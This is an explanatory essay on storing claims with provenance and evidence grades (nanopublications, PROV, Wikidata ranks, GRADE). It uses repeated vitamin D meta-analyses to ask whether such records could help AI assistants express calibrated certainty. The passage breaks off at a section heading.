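# Provenance and evidence grades on claims, and whether they help AI assistants convey certainty

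## What does it mean to attach provenance and an evidence grade to a claim?

A claim record holds one claim together with its provenance and, if someone has assigned one, an evidence grade. Provenance is information about who asserted the claim, from what source, by what method and when. An evidence grade rates how well the evidence supports the claim on a fixed scale. Both practices predate AI assistants. Medical reviewers commonly grade evidence with GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), whose four levels are high, moderate, low and very low. Some researchers publish single findings as nanopublications, which are small machine-readable records containing an assertion, its provenance and information about the record itself.

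A possible new use for these records is to help AI assistants convey the right amount of certainty about each claim. The large language models behind these assistants can write "vitamin D prevents colds" and "smoking causes lung cancer" in the same tone, though the evidence is much stronger for the second. Researchers have begun to test whether claim records help, mostly in studies from 2025 and 2026 and often with small models whose weights are openly available.

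### One claim, pooled three times

The claim that vitamin D supplements reduce acute respiratory infections, such as colds, influenza and pneumonia, is a good running example because largely the same team has pooled the randomised trials three times and reached a slightly different answer each time.

Martineau, Jolliffe and colleagues (2017), in *Vitamin D supplementation to prevent acute respiratory tract infections*, analysed individual data on 10,933 people from 25 trials. Their main result was an odds ratio of 0.88 (95 percent confidence interval 0.81 to 0.96). This ratio compares the odds of infection on vitamin D with the odds on placebo, so a value below 1 favours vitamin D, and a result is statistically significant if its whole interval is below 1. The benefit looked largest in severely deficient people who took daily or weekly doses, and the team found no benefit in trials that gave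 large single doses. They graded the evidence high.

Four years later Jolliffe, Camargo and colleagues (2021), in *Vitamin D supplementation to prevent acute respiratory infections*, added 18 trials and got 0.92. They no longer found a significant benefit among the most deficient. They also lowered the grade to moderate because small trials with unfavourable results seemed to be missing from the pool, which can happen when such trials go unpublished. The abstract of the accepted manuscript concludes that supplements were safe and reduced the risk, and the abstract published in the journal adds "although the risk reduction was small".

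In *Vitamin D supplementation to prevent acute respiratory infections*, Jolliffe, Camargo and colleagues (2025) then added three more trials, one with 15,804 participants. The odds ratio was 0.94, the confidence interval now reached 1.00, and they concluded that the trials showed no statistically significant protection.

| Analysis | Trials in main comparison | People | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Infected, vitamin D v placebo | GRADE level |
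| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Martineau and colleagues, 2017 | 25 | 10,933 | 0.88 (0.81–0.96) | 40.3% v 42.2% | High |
| Jolliffe and colleagues, 2021 | 37 | 46,166 | 0.92 (0.86–0.99) | 61.3% v 62.3% | Moderate |
| Jolliffe and colleagues, 2025 | 40 | 61,589 | 0.94 (0.88–1.00) | 48.9% v 49.6% | Moderate |

Reducing each paper to one sentence makes the finding seem to reverse, from vitamin D preventing infections to not preventing them. But the estimate only moved from 0.88 to 0.94, and the upper end of its interval rose to about the value for no effect. In 2025, whether the result was statistically significant depended on the model. The main analysis allowed the true effect to vary from trial to trial and gave a p-value of 0.057, just above the conventional limit of 0.05. Assuming one common effect for all trials gave a p-value of 0.047.

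The choice of measure also matters. *Optimal methods of vitamin D supplementation to prevent acute respiratory infections* (Wang, Porta and colleagues, 2024) pooled 43 trials and reported a risk ratio instead of an odds ratio. It was 0.99, with an interval from 0.97 to 1.01, which looks like no effect. Part of the difference is arithmetic, because when about half of the participants catch an infection anyway, an odds ratio is roughly twice as far from 1 as the risk ratio for the same data.

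A claim record for the 2025 result would have fields for the estimate and its interval, the comparison with placebo, the doses and ages, the date of the last search (30 April 2024), the statistical method, the grade and the reason for it, and a pointer to the analysis it replaces. A reader could also tell from such records that the three papers are not three independent pieces of evidence, because their teams and trials overlap. The 2021 database already included 43 of the 46 trials that supplied data in 2025.

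A grade must be attached to an exact claim, and "reduces infections" is too vague. Under *Core GRADE 2* (2025), guidance for GRADE users, reviewers can use the smallest difference that would matter to patients as their threshold. They then grade their certainty that there is an important effect if the estimate lies beyond the threshold, or that there is little or no effect if it falls short. Zeng, Hultcrantz and colleagues (2025) also recommend grading certainty in little or no effect when the estimate is smaller than any difference that could plausibly matter. The groups differed by less than one percentage point in 2025, so "moderate" could reasonably apply to the claim that vitamin D makes little or no difference. A database that stored "vitamin D reduces respiratory infections: moderate" would then attach that grade to the wrong claim.

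### Truth, probability, grade, credibility and confidence

The word "certainty" can stand for five different things, and an experiment that mixes them up measures nothing in particular.

Whether daily vitamin D lowers the infection rate in a defined population is a fact about that population. That fact did not change between 2017 and 2025, but the probability that a well-informed person should assign to the claim did. That probability depends heavily on how the claim is worded. On the 2025 figures, some reduction, however tiny, is still more likely than not, but a reduction large enough that most people would take a daily pill for it is much less likely.

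An evidence grade describes how close an estimate is likely to be to the true effect, and it is not a probability of either kind. *Patient Education and Self‐Management in Adults With Temporomandibular Disorders*, a review of treatments for jaw pain, gives the usual meanings of the four GRADE levels. High means that the reviewers are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate. Moderate means that it is probably close but could be substantially different. Low means that it may be substantially different, and very low means that it is likely to be. The grade does not show whether the estimate is of a benefit, a harm or no effect.

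Strong evidence can support a finding of no effect. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, found in 2023 that vitamin D neither reduced nor increased the proportion of people with asthma who had an attack that needed steroid treatment. The odds ratio was 1.04 (0.81 to 1.34) across 14 studies and 1,778 participants, and the reviewers called the evidence high-quality. *Effects of Remote Patient Monitoring on Health Care Utilization* includes a table of recommended phrases, which lists "little to no difference" for high certainty about a null effect. Software that treated "high" as support for vitamin D would misinterpret this result.

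The asthma review also shows that a high grade is far from a guarantee. Its 2016 edition, *Vitamin D for the management of asthma*, reported that vitamin D cut the rate of such attacks by more than a third (rate ratio 0.63), based on three studies with 680 participants, and called that evidence high-quality too. The two editions used different measures, a rate of attacks and a proportion of people, but a reader who stored both results as settled would hold two claims that are very hard to reconcile.

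The opposite error is to read a low grade as meaning that the claim is false. *Vitamin D Supplementation in Children with Asthma*, a review of earlier reviews, gives a risk ratio of 0.84 (0.65 to 1.08) for asthma attacks in children, at low certainty. Vitamin D may prevent many of those attacks or none, and the low grade means that 0.84 is a poor guide to which. The same review shows how labels in general can mislead. It rates the finding that vitamin D does not improve childhood asthma control as "certainty of evidence: high" and, on a separate scale, "credibility of evidence: class V". In the review's asthma results, every finding that lacks statistical significance is class V, so the label sounds damning here even though the reviewers trust the null result.

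For a language model, a credibility label marks how far to trust a source or passage, such as a journal, an author or a study, whereas an evidence grade covers everything known on a question. *A systematic review of psychosocial interventions for children affected by armed conflict* distinguishes the two: a study can be excellent of its kind and still add little certainty about whether a treatment works, for instance because it had no comparison group. In the vitamin D case, the grade fell even though the sources were about equally credible throughout, with peer-reviewed papers from much the same team.

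Finally, a model's confidence in its own answer is different from the strength of the evidence. Suppose a user asks how good the evidence on vitamin D and infections is, and the assistant replies "moderate" with 95 percent confidence. The 95 percent is its confidence that "moderate" is the correct answer, not that vitamin D affects infections. A model can be very sure, and right, that the evidence for something is very weak. Below, "stated confidence" means any certainty a model expresses in its output, in numbers or in words. A reader always has to ask what that certainty is about.

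### What free-text retrieval leaves behind

Many assistants that consult documents use free-text retrieval, the usual form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software splits the documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a user asks a question, the software converts it the same way, finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's, and adds them to the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. The model then writes a reply using the prompt and what it learned in training.

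This kind of closeness is mostly similarity of topic. For a question about vitamin D and respiratory infections, a good match would be a passage from *The Modulatory Role of Vitamin D in the Molecular Mechanisms of Sepsis*, which reports that a meta-analysis by Martineau and colleagues demonstrated a protective benefit from daily or weekly vitamin D, particularly in deficient people. The passage omits the effect size, the year, the two later analyses, and the fact that the pooled studies were randomised trials. It also places the meta-analysis right after a sentence on observational associations, which are much weaker evidence of cause than trials.

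A passage from *From Routine Supplementation to Targeted Repletion* would match equally well, and it does report the 2025 update and argues against presenting vitamin D as a general way to prevent respiratory infections. The assistant's answer, yes or no, may depend on which of the two passages ranks higher. Preferring official guidelines would not fix this because, as *The 2024 Endocrine Society Guideline on Vitamin D* points out, the update appeared after the guideline panel had finished reviewing the evidence.

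The 2017 abstract includes the high rating, but the 2021 and 2025 papers give the moderate rating only in the body. An assistant that retrieves all three abstracts therefore receives only the outdated high rating.

Developers can avoid these problems by attaching titles and dates to passages, and a careful author can write the caveats into the text, as the second passage shows. The quality of the passages therefore matters in the experiments, because claim records might easily outperform careless passages but be no better than good ones.

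### Measuring calibration

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is right about 90 percent of the time when it says "90 percent". To compute the expected calibration error, researchers group answers with similar stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. If six of ten statements made at 90 percent confidence are true, the gap for that group is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3.

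The same model could bring the gap to zero by attaching 60 percent to all ten statements, but this would not distinguish the six true statements from the four false ones. The Brier score also depends on how well the probabilities separate true statements from false ones. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a true statement counts as 1 and a false one as 0, and lower is better. Ten statements at 90 percent, six of them true, score (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33. At 60 percent throughout, they score 0.24. A model that gave 90 percent to the six true statements and 10 percent to the four false ones would score 0.01.

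A change in accuracy, the share of answers that are correct, can change these numbers even when the model expresses certainty the same way. Suppose better sources raise the share of true statements from 60 to 80 percent, and the model keeps assigning 90 percent confidence to every statement. The calibration gap shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1, but the model is still as confident in its false statements as in its true ones.

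Graded evidence needs another measure, because grades have an order. If the correct level is "high", then "very high" is a near miss and "low" is a bad one. Koneru, Joe and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, tested models on claims from the U.S. National Climate Assessment, whose authors rate their confidence as very high, high, medium or low. They chose the ranked probability score because the Brier score can treat all wrong levels as equally wrong. With the levels in order, the score is

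RPS = Σ (Pₖ − Tₖ)², summed over the cut points k between neighbouring levels.

Pₖ is the total probability the model assigns to the levels up to cut point k, and Tₖ is 1 if the correct level is among them and 0 otherwise. Four levels have three cut points, so T has three values, which are 0, 1 and 1 when "high" is the correct level.

A forecast of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0) has running totals 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0, so it scores 0.36 + 0.01 + 0 = 0.37. A forecast of (0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6) has running totals 0, 0.1 and 0.4, so it scores 0 + 0.81 + 0.36 = 1.17. Both forecasts favour a wrong level, but the first misses by one step and the second by two. Moving the first forecast's 0.6 from "very high" to "low", while keeping its 0.3 and 0.1 in place, raises the ranked probability score from 0.37 to 0.85 but leaves the Brier score, summed over the four levels, at 0.86.

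Koneru and colleagues treat the experts' confidence level as the correct answer, so a good score means that a model's ratings of the strength of the evidence match the experts' ratings. It does not mean that claims the model rates "very high" are true more often. If the experts are overconfident, a model that matches them perfectly will be overconfident too.

### The proposal

*Design Sketches* (25 December 2025), from the research organisation Forethought, describes five tools for helping people work out what to trust. The most ambitious is provenance tracing, in which "every piece of information comes with machine-readable metadata about its epistemic status". Software would break documents into single claims and tag each one, for example as a new finding or a repeated citation. It would follow the citations back to the original data and score the reliability of each link in the chain,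 allowing for circular citation and conflicts of interest. Public databases would store the results, and readers could tap any claim to see its history.

Forethought sees no obvious technical obstacle but lists several difficulties. Language models make mistakes, which would pile up if models processed one another's output. Full coverage would be expensive. The system makes most sense at large scale, so it is hard to start. Judgements of credibility are also partly subjective, whereas citations are largely a matter of fact. One suggested starting point is to build high-quality knowledge graphs (databases of facts stored as entities joined by named relations) for retrieval-based AI models in fields where reliability is crucial. *Some tools for collective epistemics* (Forethought, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2026) brought the sketches to an online forum, where one reader objected that browser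 extensions almost never win wide adoption and another suggested bundling the tools into the AI instead.

That suggestion makes the assistant the main reader of the records. It also assumes that a model will use the grades it receives, which the sketch does not test. For the vitamin D claim, the assistant would have to read an odds ratio of 0.94 and the word "moderate", then tell the user that supplements probably make little difference to most people's risk of infection. It would also have to keep to that answer when the user has already bought the pills and wants a different one.

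## How is a claim stored together with its sources?

An assistant can look up a claim record only if someone has written the claim in a form that software can parse. Most formats for this use the Resource Description Framework (RDF), a web standard that breaks information into triples of a subject, a predicate and an object, as in "vitamin D, reduces, respiratory infections". The subject and predicate are identifiers that look like web addresses, so two databases can refer to the same thing by using the same identifier. The object is either another identifier or a value, such as a number or a date.

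A single triple holds very little information. In *The Semantic Ladder*, Vogt (2026) uses the example "Specimen X has a mass of 4.96 grams." Under a common biomedical pattern, the specimen, its mass, the number and the unit each have a separate place in the graph, and some of the triples that connect them mean little by themselves. The vitamin D result needs even more triples because its odds ratio of 0.94 is a property of the comparison between vitamin D and placebo, so the comparison needs its own identifier.

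A triple also has no slot for a source, but a source can be attached to a named graph, which is a set of triples with its own identifier. That identifier can be the subject of further triples, such as "graph 1, was derived from, the 2025 paper".

### The vitamin D claim as a nanopublication

Groth, Gibson and Velterop (2010), in *The anatomy of a nanopublication*, used named graphs to define a format for single scientific statements. A nanopublication now consists of four graphs: a head, an assertion, provenance and publication information. The 2025 vitamin D result might look like this in a simplified notation, where "a" means "is a" and a semicolon means that the next line has the same subject:

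```
:head {
  :record         a                      np:Nanopublication ;
                  np:hasAssertion        :assertion ;
                  np:hasProvenance       :provenance ;
                  np:hasPublicationInfo  :pubinfo .
}
:assertion {
  :comparison     ex:treatment           ex:vitaminD ;
                  ex:control             ex:placebo ;
                  ex:outcome             ex:acuteRespiratoryInfection ;
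                  ex:oddsRatio           0.94 ;
                  ex:interval95          "0.88 to 1.00" .
}
:provenance {
  :assertion      prov:wasDerivedFrom    ex:Jolliffe2025 ;
                  prov:wasGeneratedBy    ex:pooling2025 .
  ex:pooling2025  ex:trials              40 ;
                  ex:participants        61589 ;
                  ex:lastSearch          "2024-04-30" .
}
:pubinfo {
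  :record         dct:creator            ex:curator ;
                  dct:created            "2026-12-01" .
}
```

The names that begin with np, prov and dct belong to published vocabularies, and the ex names are inventions for this example.

The head lists the other three graphs, and the assertion contains the claim. The provenance graph describes how the assertion came about, which can include the methods behind it (Bucur, Kuhn and colleagues, 2022, *Nanopublication-Based Semantic Publishing and Reviewing*). The publication information describes the record itself. In this example, Jolliffe's team produced the estimate and a curator typed it in later. If the curator had typed 0.49 instead of 0.94, a reader could use the publication information to find out whom to ask about it.

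The nanopublication format has no fixed place for an evidence grade. A curator could add one to the provenance graph, or publish a second nanopublication whose assertion is "the first assertion, has GRADE level, moderate". The second option seems better, because a grade is a judgement that particular people made on a particular date, so it should have its own provenance. Attaching the grade to a named graph also ties it to exact figures, but the curator would still have to state whether "moderate" refers to some benefit or to little or no difference.

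### Tracing how a claim came about

The prov terms in the example come from PROV, a family of standards from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). *PROV-O* (2013), the RDF version, has three basic types. An entity is a thing, such as a dataset or a chart. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or generates entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program that is responsible for an entity or an activity.

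In W3C's worked example, a man named Derek groups government crime figures by region, using a list of regions from a civil action group, then draws a bar chart on behalf of a national newspaper. The figures, the list and the chart are entities. Grouping and drawing are activities. Derek, the newspaper, the government and the action group are agents. A reader who doubts the chart can follow the links back and find that the regions came from the action group.

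For vitamin D, the trial datasets would be entities, the pooling would be an activity that used them, and Jolliffe's team would be the agent. If the records for 2021 and 2025 both listed their trials, a program could compare the lists and find the overlap. PROV also has a link for revisions, which could connect the 2025 analysis to the 2021 one.

Storing a claim with its sources is of little use if someone can later change the record unnoticed. Kuhn and Dumontier (2015), in *Making Digital Artifacts on the Web Verifiable and Reliable*, therefore proposed trusty URIs (a URI is the general form of a web address), which contain a cryptographic hash. The hash is a short code that software computes from the content, and it changes whenever the content does. Each trusty URI ends with a two-character code for the type of content and 43 characters that encode a 256-bit hash. For RDF, the software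 sorts the triples before computing the hash, so their order in the file doesn't affect the hash.

Anyone with a copy of the record can recompute the hash and compare it with the identifier. The copy can come from any server, even an untrusted one, according to the project's page *Trusty URIs make digital artifacts verifiable, immutable, and permanent*. If someone had changed 0.94 to 0.84, the recomputed hash would not match the identifier. The check detects only changes to the record, so a false claim can still pass it.

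### Making room for opposing evidence

An ordinary nanopublication has no standard place for evidence against its claim. Three other formats do.

| Format | Form of the claim | Evidence against it | Mark of strength |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nanopublication | Triples | No fixed place | None |
| Micropublication | A sentence, with triples optional | "Challenges" links to claims, data or methods | None |
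| Wikidata statement | One property and its value | Rival statements with their own references | Rank, and optional qualifiers such as "disputed" |
| Extended nanopublication | Triples | Links to conflicting sentences | A computed score and a label of reliable or unreliable |

Clark, Ciccarese and Goble (2014) objected in *Micropublications* that a bare statement with a source is enough only for settled facts. An early example of a nanopublication was "mosquitos transmit malaria", which has been established for over a century, but a researcher in the late nineteenth century would have needed to see the evidence before believing it.

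A micropublication can be as small as one sentence with the name of its author. Larger ones link the sentence to data, methods and other papers through two relations, "supports" and "challenges". Support passes along a chain, so a method that supports a dataset also supports any claim based on that dataset. A challenge can target the claim or something that supports it. For example, the signs of missing trials in 2021 challenge the pooled data behind the claim that vitamin D reduces infections, but don't contradict the claim itself. A micropublication could show that the challenge applies to the data.

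Clark and colleagues wanted these chains because citations often don't lead to evidence. They describe an analysis of more than 300 publications on one neuromuscular disorder, which found that reviews in reputable journals presented statements as facts when there was no evidence at the end of the citations. Micropublications would make such gaps visible. But the links have no weights, so one case report and a pool of 40 trials would both be recorded only as "supporting" a claim.

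Wikidata, a knowledge graph edited by volunteers and bots, is far larger than any collection of nanopublications. Falquet and Aljalbout (2026), in *Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers*, counted 1.62 billion statements at the start of 2025. Each statement gives an entity a property and a value, and it should have at least one reference to a source. About 20 percent of statements also have qualifiers, which add details such as a date or a place. Some qualifiers express doubt. For instance, Wikidata lists Constantine of Preslav as the creator of the Cyrillic script with the qualifier "hypothesis".

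Every statement also has a rank of preferred, normal or deprecated. According to Wikidata's *Help:Ranking*, queries leave out deprecated statements by default, although the database keeps them. When Wikimedia Deutschland, which develops Wikidata, was planning ranks, it said they would let editors include statements that everyone agrees are bogus but that have historical value. It added that Wikidata is "not about truth" but about collecting statements with references.

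Editors use ranks for several purposes, so a rank does not always reflect the strength of the evidence. "Preferred" may only mark the newest of several population figures. Falquet and Aljalbout note that editors can add a qualifier that gives the reason for a rank. Without one, a program cannot determine whether an editor deprecated a statement because of weak evidence, an outdated value, or a typing error.

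In *Extending Nanopublications with Knowledge Provenance for Multi-Source Scientific Assertions*, Giachelle, Marchesin and colleagues (2025) describe how to store a claim drawn from many papers. Their software reads sentences from many articles about how a gene's activity relates to a cancer, and combines them into the most probable statement. Because no single paper is the source of that statement, they added another graph to the nanopublication. It lists the sentences that support the statement and those that conflict with it, along with a certainty score. The graph can also label a statement unreliable and record whether the evidence is insufficient or contrasting. They published 197,511 statements in this format.

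Of the four formats, this one is closest to a claim with an evidence grade. But an algorithm computes the certainty by combining sentences, whereas people who grade medical evidence look at how researchers ran the studies. Counting sentences is also risky, because three sentences, one from each of the overlapping vitamin D papers, could look like three separate findings.

### When the attribution is true and the claim is false

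All these formats store statements of the form "according to X, p". Vitali and Pasqual (2026), in *Provenance-Enhanced Statements in Knowledge Graphs*, point out that such a statement can be true while p is false. For example, Archbishop Ussher did date the creation of the Earth to 4004 BC, but he was wrong. The statement can also be false while p is true, as in "According to Giorgio Vasari, Pablo Picasso painted Guernica". Picasso did paint Guernica, but Vasari died three centuries before Picasso was born.

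Checking who made a claim is therefore separate from checking whether the claim is true. An accurate record of the 2017 vitamin D paper would show that Martineau's team gave a grade of "high". That is still true, even though largely the same team later lowered the grade.

In provenance standards, attaching a source to a triple generally does not change what the triple means. Vitali and Pasqual think this loses information that ordinary verbs convey, since "X proves p", "X believes p" and "X supposes p" commit a reader to very different things. They propose sorting each source's statements into sets and comparing these with r, the set of accepted facts. A set of knowledge contains only facts in r. A set of conjectures contains all of r plus some guesses. A set of beliefs can contain anything, provided it does not contradict itself.

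The set a claim is stored in determines what software may conclude from it. If a database lists Alice as *knowing* that Moby Dick is a whale, the software adds this to the facts and can infer that Moby Dick is a mammal. If the database lists Bruce as *believing* that whales are fish, the software keeps this belief in Bruce's set and can report that it conflicts with the facts. Vitali and Pasqual have built a prototype that works this way.

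What the software accepts as fact therefore depends heavily on the curator's choice of verb. If a curator had recorded in 2017 that Martineau's team *knew* that vitamin D prevents infections, the software would have added the benefit to its facts. "Believed" would have been safer, but it covers everything from a hunch to a conclusion from 25 trials, because the sets have no degrees of support. Evidence grades add those degrees.

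Vitali and Pasqual also suggest that naming a source is a sign of doubt, because people rarely attribute what they consider obvious. This may be true of ordinary writing, but in a database where every claim has a source, having one cannot distinguish doubtful claims from the rest.

### Who vouches for a record?

Anyone can write a nanopublication, so users need a way to tell researchers from spammers. *A Robust Decentralized Infrastructure for Trust-Aware Open Knowledge Sharing* (2026) describes how the current nanopublication network does this. Its servers, called registries, accept only records that the publisher has digitally signed with a private cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The publisher also issues a declaration, a nanopublication that links the key to a person, usually through an ORCID (a researcher's identification number). Other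 people can then endorse the declaration in their own nanopublications.

Registries use these endorsements to compute a trust score for each publisher with an algorithm called IDEBT (Iterative Declaration-Endorsement Bounded Trust). A registry's operator chooses a list of seed agents, and a fixed trust budget of 1 flows outwards from them. Each account keeps 10 percent of the share it receives and divides the rest equally among the people it endorses, so an account that receives a share s and endorses n people with one key each passes 0.9s / n to each of them. The algorithm follows endorsements for at most ten hops and ignores accounts whose share is below one ten-billionth.

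Suppose the list names two seeds, Ana and Ben. The starting point also keeps 10 percent, so Ana and Ben split the remaining 0.9 and receive 0.45 each. Ana endorses Chen and Dee, so Ana keeps 0.045 and they split the remaining 0.405, receiving 0.2025 each. Chen and Dee each keep 0.02025, less than half of what Ana keeps, because they are one hop further from the start and split what Ana passed on.

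Suppose Chen invents a thousand colleagues and endorses them all. They split the 0.18225 that Chen passes on, so each gets about 0.00018. No matter how the fake accounts endorse one another, they and Chen together cannot hold more than the 0.2025 that reached Chen.

The limit on trust does not fully limit the number of records, though. Registries use the trust scores to set how much each account may publish, but the published formula gives every trusted account a minimum allowance, so Chen's thousand fake accounts would each receive it. The developers have tested the network's speed and capacity but have not yet tested the trust system against attackers.

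The scores measure trust in publishers, not support for claims. Endorsers approve a declaration about a person and a key, regardless of what that person later publishes. If Ana recorded both the 2017 vitamin D result, graded "high", and the 2025 result, graded "moderate", both records would have the same score. An assistant could use the score as a credibility label, but using it as an evidence grade would be a mistake. Registries can also choose different seeds, so a publisher's score may differ between registries.

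Few people use the network so far. On 4 May 2026, one public registry held 79,672 nanopublications from 616 signing agents. A single bot had signed 30,089 of them, about 41 percent of the 73,603 that the developers could attribute to keys in the registry's trust calculation. The top ten agents accounted for about 87 percent, and the others averaged roughly 16 records each. Only 44 keys had issued endorsements. Some records are housekeeping, such as declarations and endorsements, so fewer than 79,672 are scientific claims.

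Giachelle and colleagues put the worldwide total at more than 10 million, much higher than this registry's count. They mention several teams that converted whole biological databases into nanopublications. Programs therefore appear to write most nanopublications, and researchers seldom write them for their own findings. An assistant that relied on this network today would probably find no record for most medical questions.

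### Correcting a record

A nanopublication's identifier depends on its content, so any edit gives it a new identifier. To correct a nanopublication, the author publishes another one that refers to the original and retracts or supersedes it. Registries keep the original and flag it as invalid, so old links keep working. A registry can delete its own copy in special cases, such as when the law requires it. If someone retracts an endorsement, the next trust calculation leaves it out.

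Wikidata's editors change statements in place, at a rate of 300 to 1,100 edits a minute. The older versions survive in the edit history. *WiDiff* (Cortés, Ehrlinger and colleagues, 2026) points out that none of Wikidata's own data formats supports analytical queries over the whole history, and presents a tool that does.

A mistyped odds ratio should clearly be corrected, but new evidence is harder to handle. A record that Martineau's team reported 0.88 in 2017 remains true, and flagging it would wrongly suggest an error, but a record of 0.88 as the best current estimate would have needed replacing in 2021 and again in 2025. The curator therefore has to make clear from the start whether a record describes a reported result or the best current estimate.

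The flag also depends on someone publishing the correction. If a journal withdrew a paper, nanopublications based on it would still look valid until someone retracted those nanopublications too. Software that had saved a copy would then have to check the registry again to detect the retraction.

### Why would anyone write the records?

The low numbers fit an old objection that writing records takes authors more effort than it is worth to them. Clark and colleagues observed in 2014 that earlier experiments with machine-readable abstracts had faltered because authors had little incentive to formalise their claims and poor tools for doing so. Their own sample nanopublication needed several layers of triples for a fairly simple claim about a drug that slows Alzheimer's disease in mice. Vogt adds that authors often have to commit to formal categories before they know how anyone will use the data,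 and that formalising claims excludes people without technical training.

Some proposals require less formalisation. In *Broadening the Scope of Nanopublications* (2013), Kuhn, Barbano and colleagues proposed that authors could use an English sentence as the assertion, since formal triples might be impractical for most claims. They also argued that citations of individual claims would reward authors for the work. Micropublications likewise accept ordinary sentences and leave formalisation to curators. Vogt proposes that people enter plain text first and formalise it in stages as needed, perhaps with help from language models. His proposal is a conceptual design without an implementation, so it includes no figures on how much effort this would save.

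Researchers write few of these records, so the promise of extra citations has evidently not persuaded many of them. Plain sentences are a better answer, particularly if the main reader is a language model, which can read English and needs triples less than older software did. The author would then mostly have to add the source, the date and the grade. But the English sentences that Kuhn and colleagues proposed must be "absolute", meaning that they omit words such as "probably" and leave any doubt to the rest of the record. An assistant that retrieved only the sentence would get "vitamin D reduces respiratory infections" with no indication of how uncertain the claim is.

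## How do experts grade evidence, and how reliable are the grades?

Medical reviewers usually use GRADE ratings to express how certain the evidence is. They consider all the studies that bear on a question and rate each outcome separately, so vitamin D can have one grade for preventing infections and another for causing side effects. Over 20 years, GRADE's developers had spread their guidance across many papers, and some of it was out of date. In 2025 they published a shorter version called Core GRADE. They give their reasons in *Why Core GRADE is needed* (2025).

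### From study design to final grade

The starting level depends on the study design. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts randomised trials at high certainty and other studies of treatments at low. Without randomisation, people who take a treatment may differ from people who don't in ways that statistical adjustment can't fully remove. Harms that only treated people can suffer are an exception. A study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy found 0.85 bowel perforations per 1,000. This is high-certainty evidence even without a comparison group, because bowels rarely perforate by themselves.

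Reviewers then look for five kinds of problem.

| Reason to rate down | The concern | Vitamin D and infections, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk of bias | Flaws in how researchers ran the studies, such as losing track of many participants | Unclear risk in 5 of 46 trials, low in the rest |
| Inconsistency | Results that differ more than chance would explain | About 26% of the variation between trials is beyond chance |
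| Indirectness | People, treatments or outcomes that don't match the question | Trials in 24 countries, with ages from birth to 100 |
| Imprecision | Too few participants or too wide an interval | Odds ratio between 0.88 and 1.00 |
| Publication bias | Missing studies with unwelcome results | Small unfavourable trials seem to be missing |

A serious problem lowers the evidence grade by one level and a very serious one lowers it by two, according to a table from the RECOVER Initiative, which writes guidelines for resuscitating animals. Jolliffe and colleagues lowered the grade for the evidence on vitamin D by one level, to moderate, because of publication bias.

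The evidence that some vitamin D trials were missing was a funnel plot, which charts each trial's result against its precision. Large trials should cluster near the pooled estimate, and small ones should scatter evenly on both sides. The small vitamin D trials leaned towards a benefit, and a test for lopsidedness gave a p-value of 0.002. But Guyatt and colleagues warn that small trials can also lean one way because they are more biased, or because their staff followed the treatment plan more faithfully. Missing trials are a real problem in medicine. Of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration, the agency judged 38 positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were published as if they were positive.

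Assessing risk of bias takes more steps. Reviewers mark each trial as low or high risk, and if high-risk trials carry most of the statistical weight, the reviewers usually lower the grade. Otherwise, they compare the results of the low-risk and high-risk trials. In a review of corticosteroids for pneumonia, treatment shortened hospital stays by 1 day in the low-risk trials and by 4.4 days in the high-risk trials. The reviewers used only the low-risk trials and did not lower the grade. When both groups of trials give similar results, reviewers can pool them all without lowering the grade, since the flaws evidently had little effect on the results.

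Reviewers can also raise the grade of evidence from non-randomised studies. Guyatt and colleagues consider adding one level if the relative risk is above 2 or below 0.5, and two levels if it is above 5 or below 0.2, because hidden differences between groups rarely explain such large effects. For example, babies who slept on their fronts had 4.46 times the odds of sudden infant death, which would raise the evidence from low to moderate. Reviewers can also add a level if larger doses have larger effects, but this can mislead. Several studies found more pancreatic cancer in people who drank more coffee, but smoking turned out to explain the link, because heavier smokers drank more coffee.

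The GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* lists another reason to rate evidence up, which is that the remaining bias would have made the effect look smaller. Core GRADE leaves this reason out. For example, if doctors gave a drug mostly to their sickest patients and those patients still did better than the rest, the true benefit is probably at least as large as it looks.

### A different threshold, a different grade

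A grade applies to an exact claim, so it can change with the choice of threshold even when the data stay the same. In an example from *Core GRADE 2*, corticosteroids prevented 29 deaths per 1,000 pneumonia patients, with an interval from 6 to 52. Reviewers grading the claim that the drugs prevent some deaths would not lower the grade for imprecision, because the whole interval is above zero. The same is true if the smallest difference that matters is 5 deaths per 1,000. If they set that threshold at 10, however, they would lower the grade, because the interval includes effects too small to matter. Reviewers who are unsure whether to lower a grade by one level or two can first decide which wording fits best, such as "likely" or "may", and then choose the grade that matches it.

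Applying these rules to vitamin D gives several grades. Core GRADE users work with absolute differences, so they would first convert the odds ratio. In the placebo groups, 49.6 percent of people caught an infection, which corresponds to odds of 0.984. Multiplying by 0.94 gives odds of 0.925, or a risk of 48.1 percent, so about 15 fewer people per 1,000 would catch an infection. The ends of the interval correspond to 32 fewer people and no difference. (The raw percentages differ by only 7 per 1,000, because the pooling method gives small trials more weight than a headcount would.)

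| Smallest difference that matters | Claim to grade | Does the interval cross the threshold? | Resulting grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 fewer per 1,000 | Vitamin D has an important benefit | Yes | Low |
| 20 fewer per 1,000 | Vitamin D makes little or no difference | Yes | Low or moderate |
| 50 fewer per 1,000 | Vitamin D makes little or no difference | No | Moderate or high |

The lower grade in each row includes a one-level deduction for missing trials, and another if the interval crosses the threshold. The higher grade includes no deduction for missing trials. If unfavourable trials are missing, the true benefit is smaller than it looks, which supports the claim of little or no difference. Guyatt and colleagues accept this argument for flaws within trials, and it seems to apply equally to missing trials.

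The table shows that a claim record needs the threshold as well as the grade. It is not a criticism of the rating by Jolliffe's team, who published two months before these rules appeared.

### Climate science, intelligence work and cancer genetics

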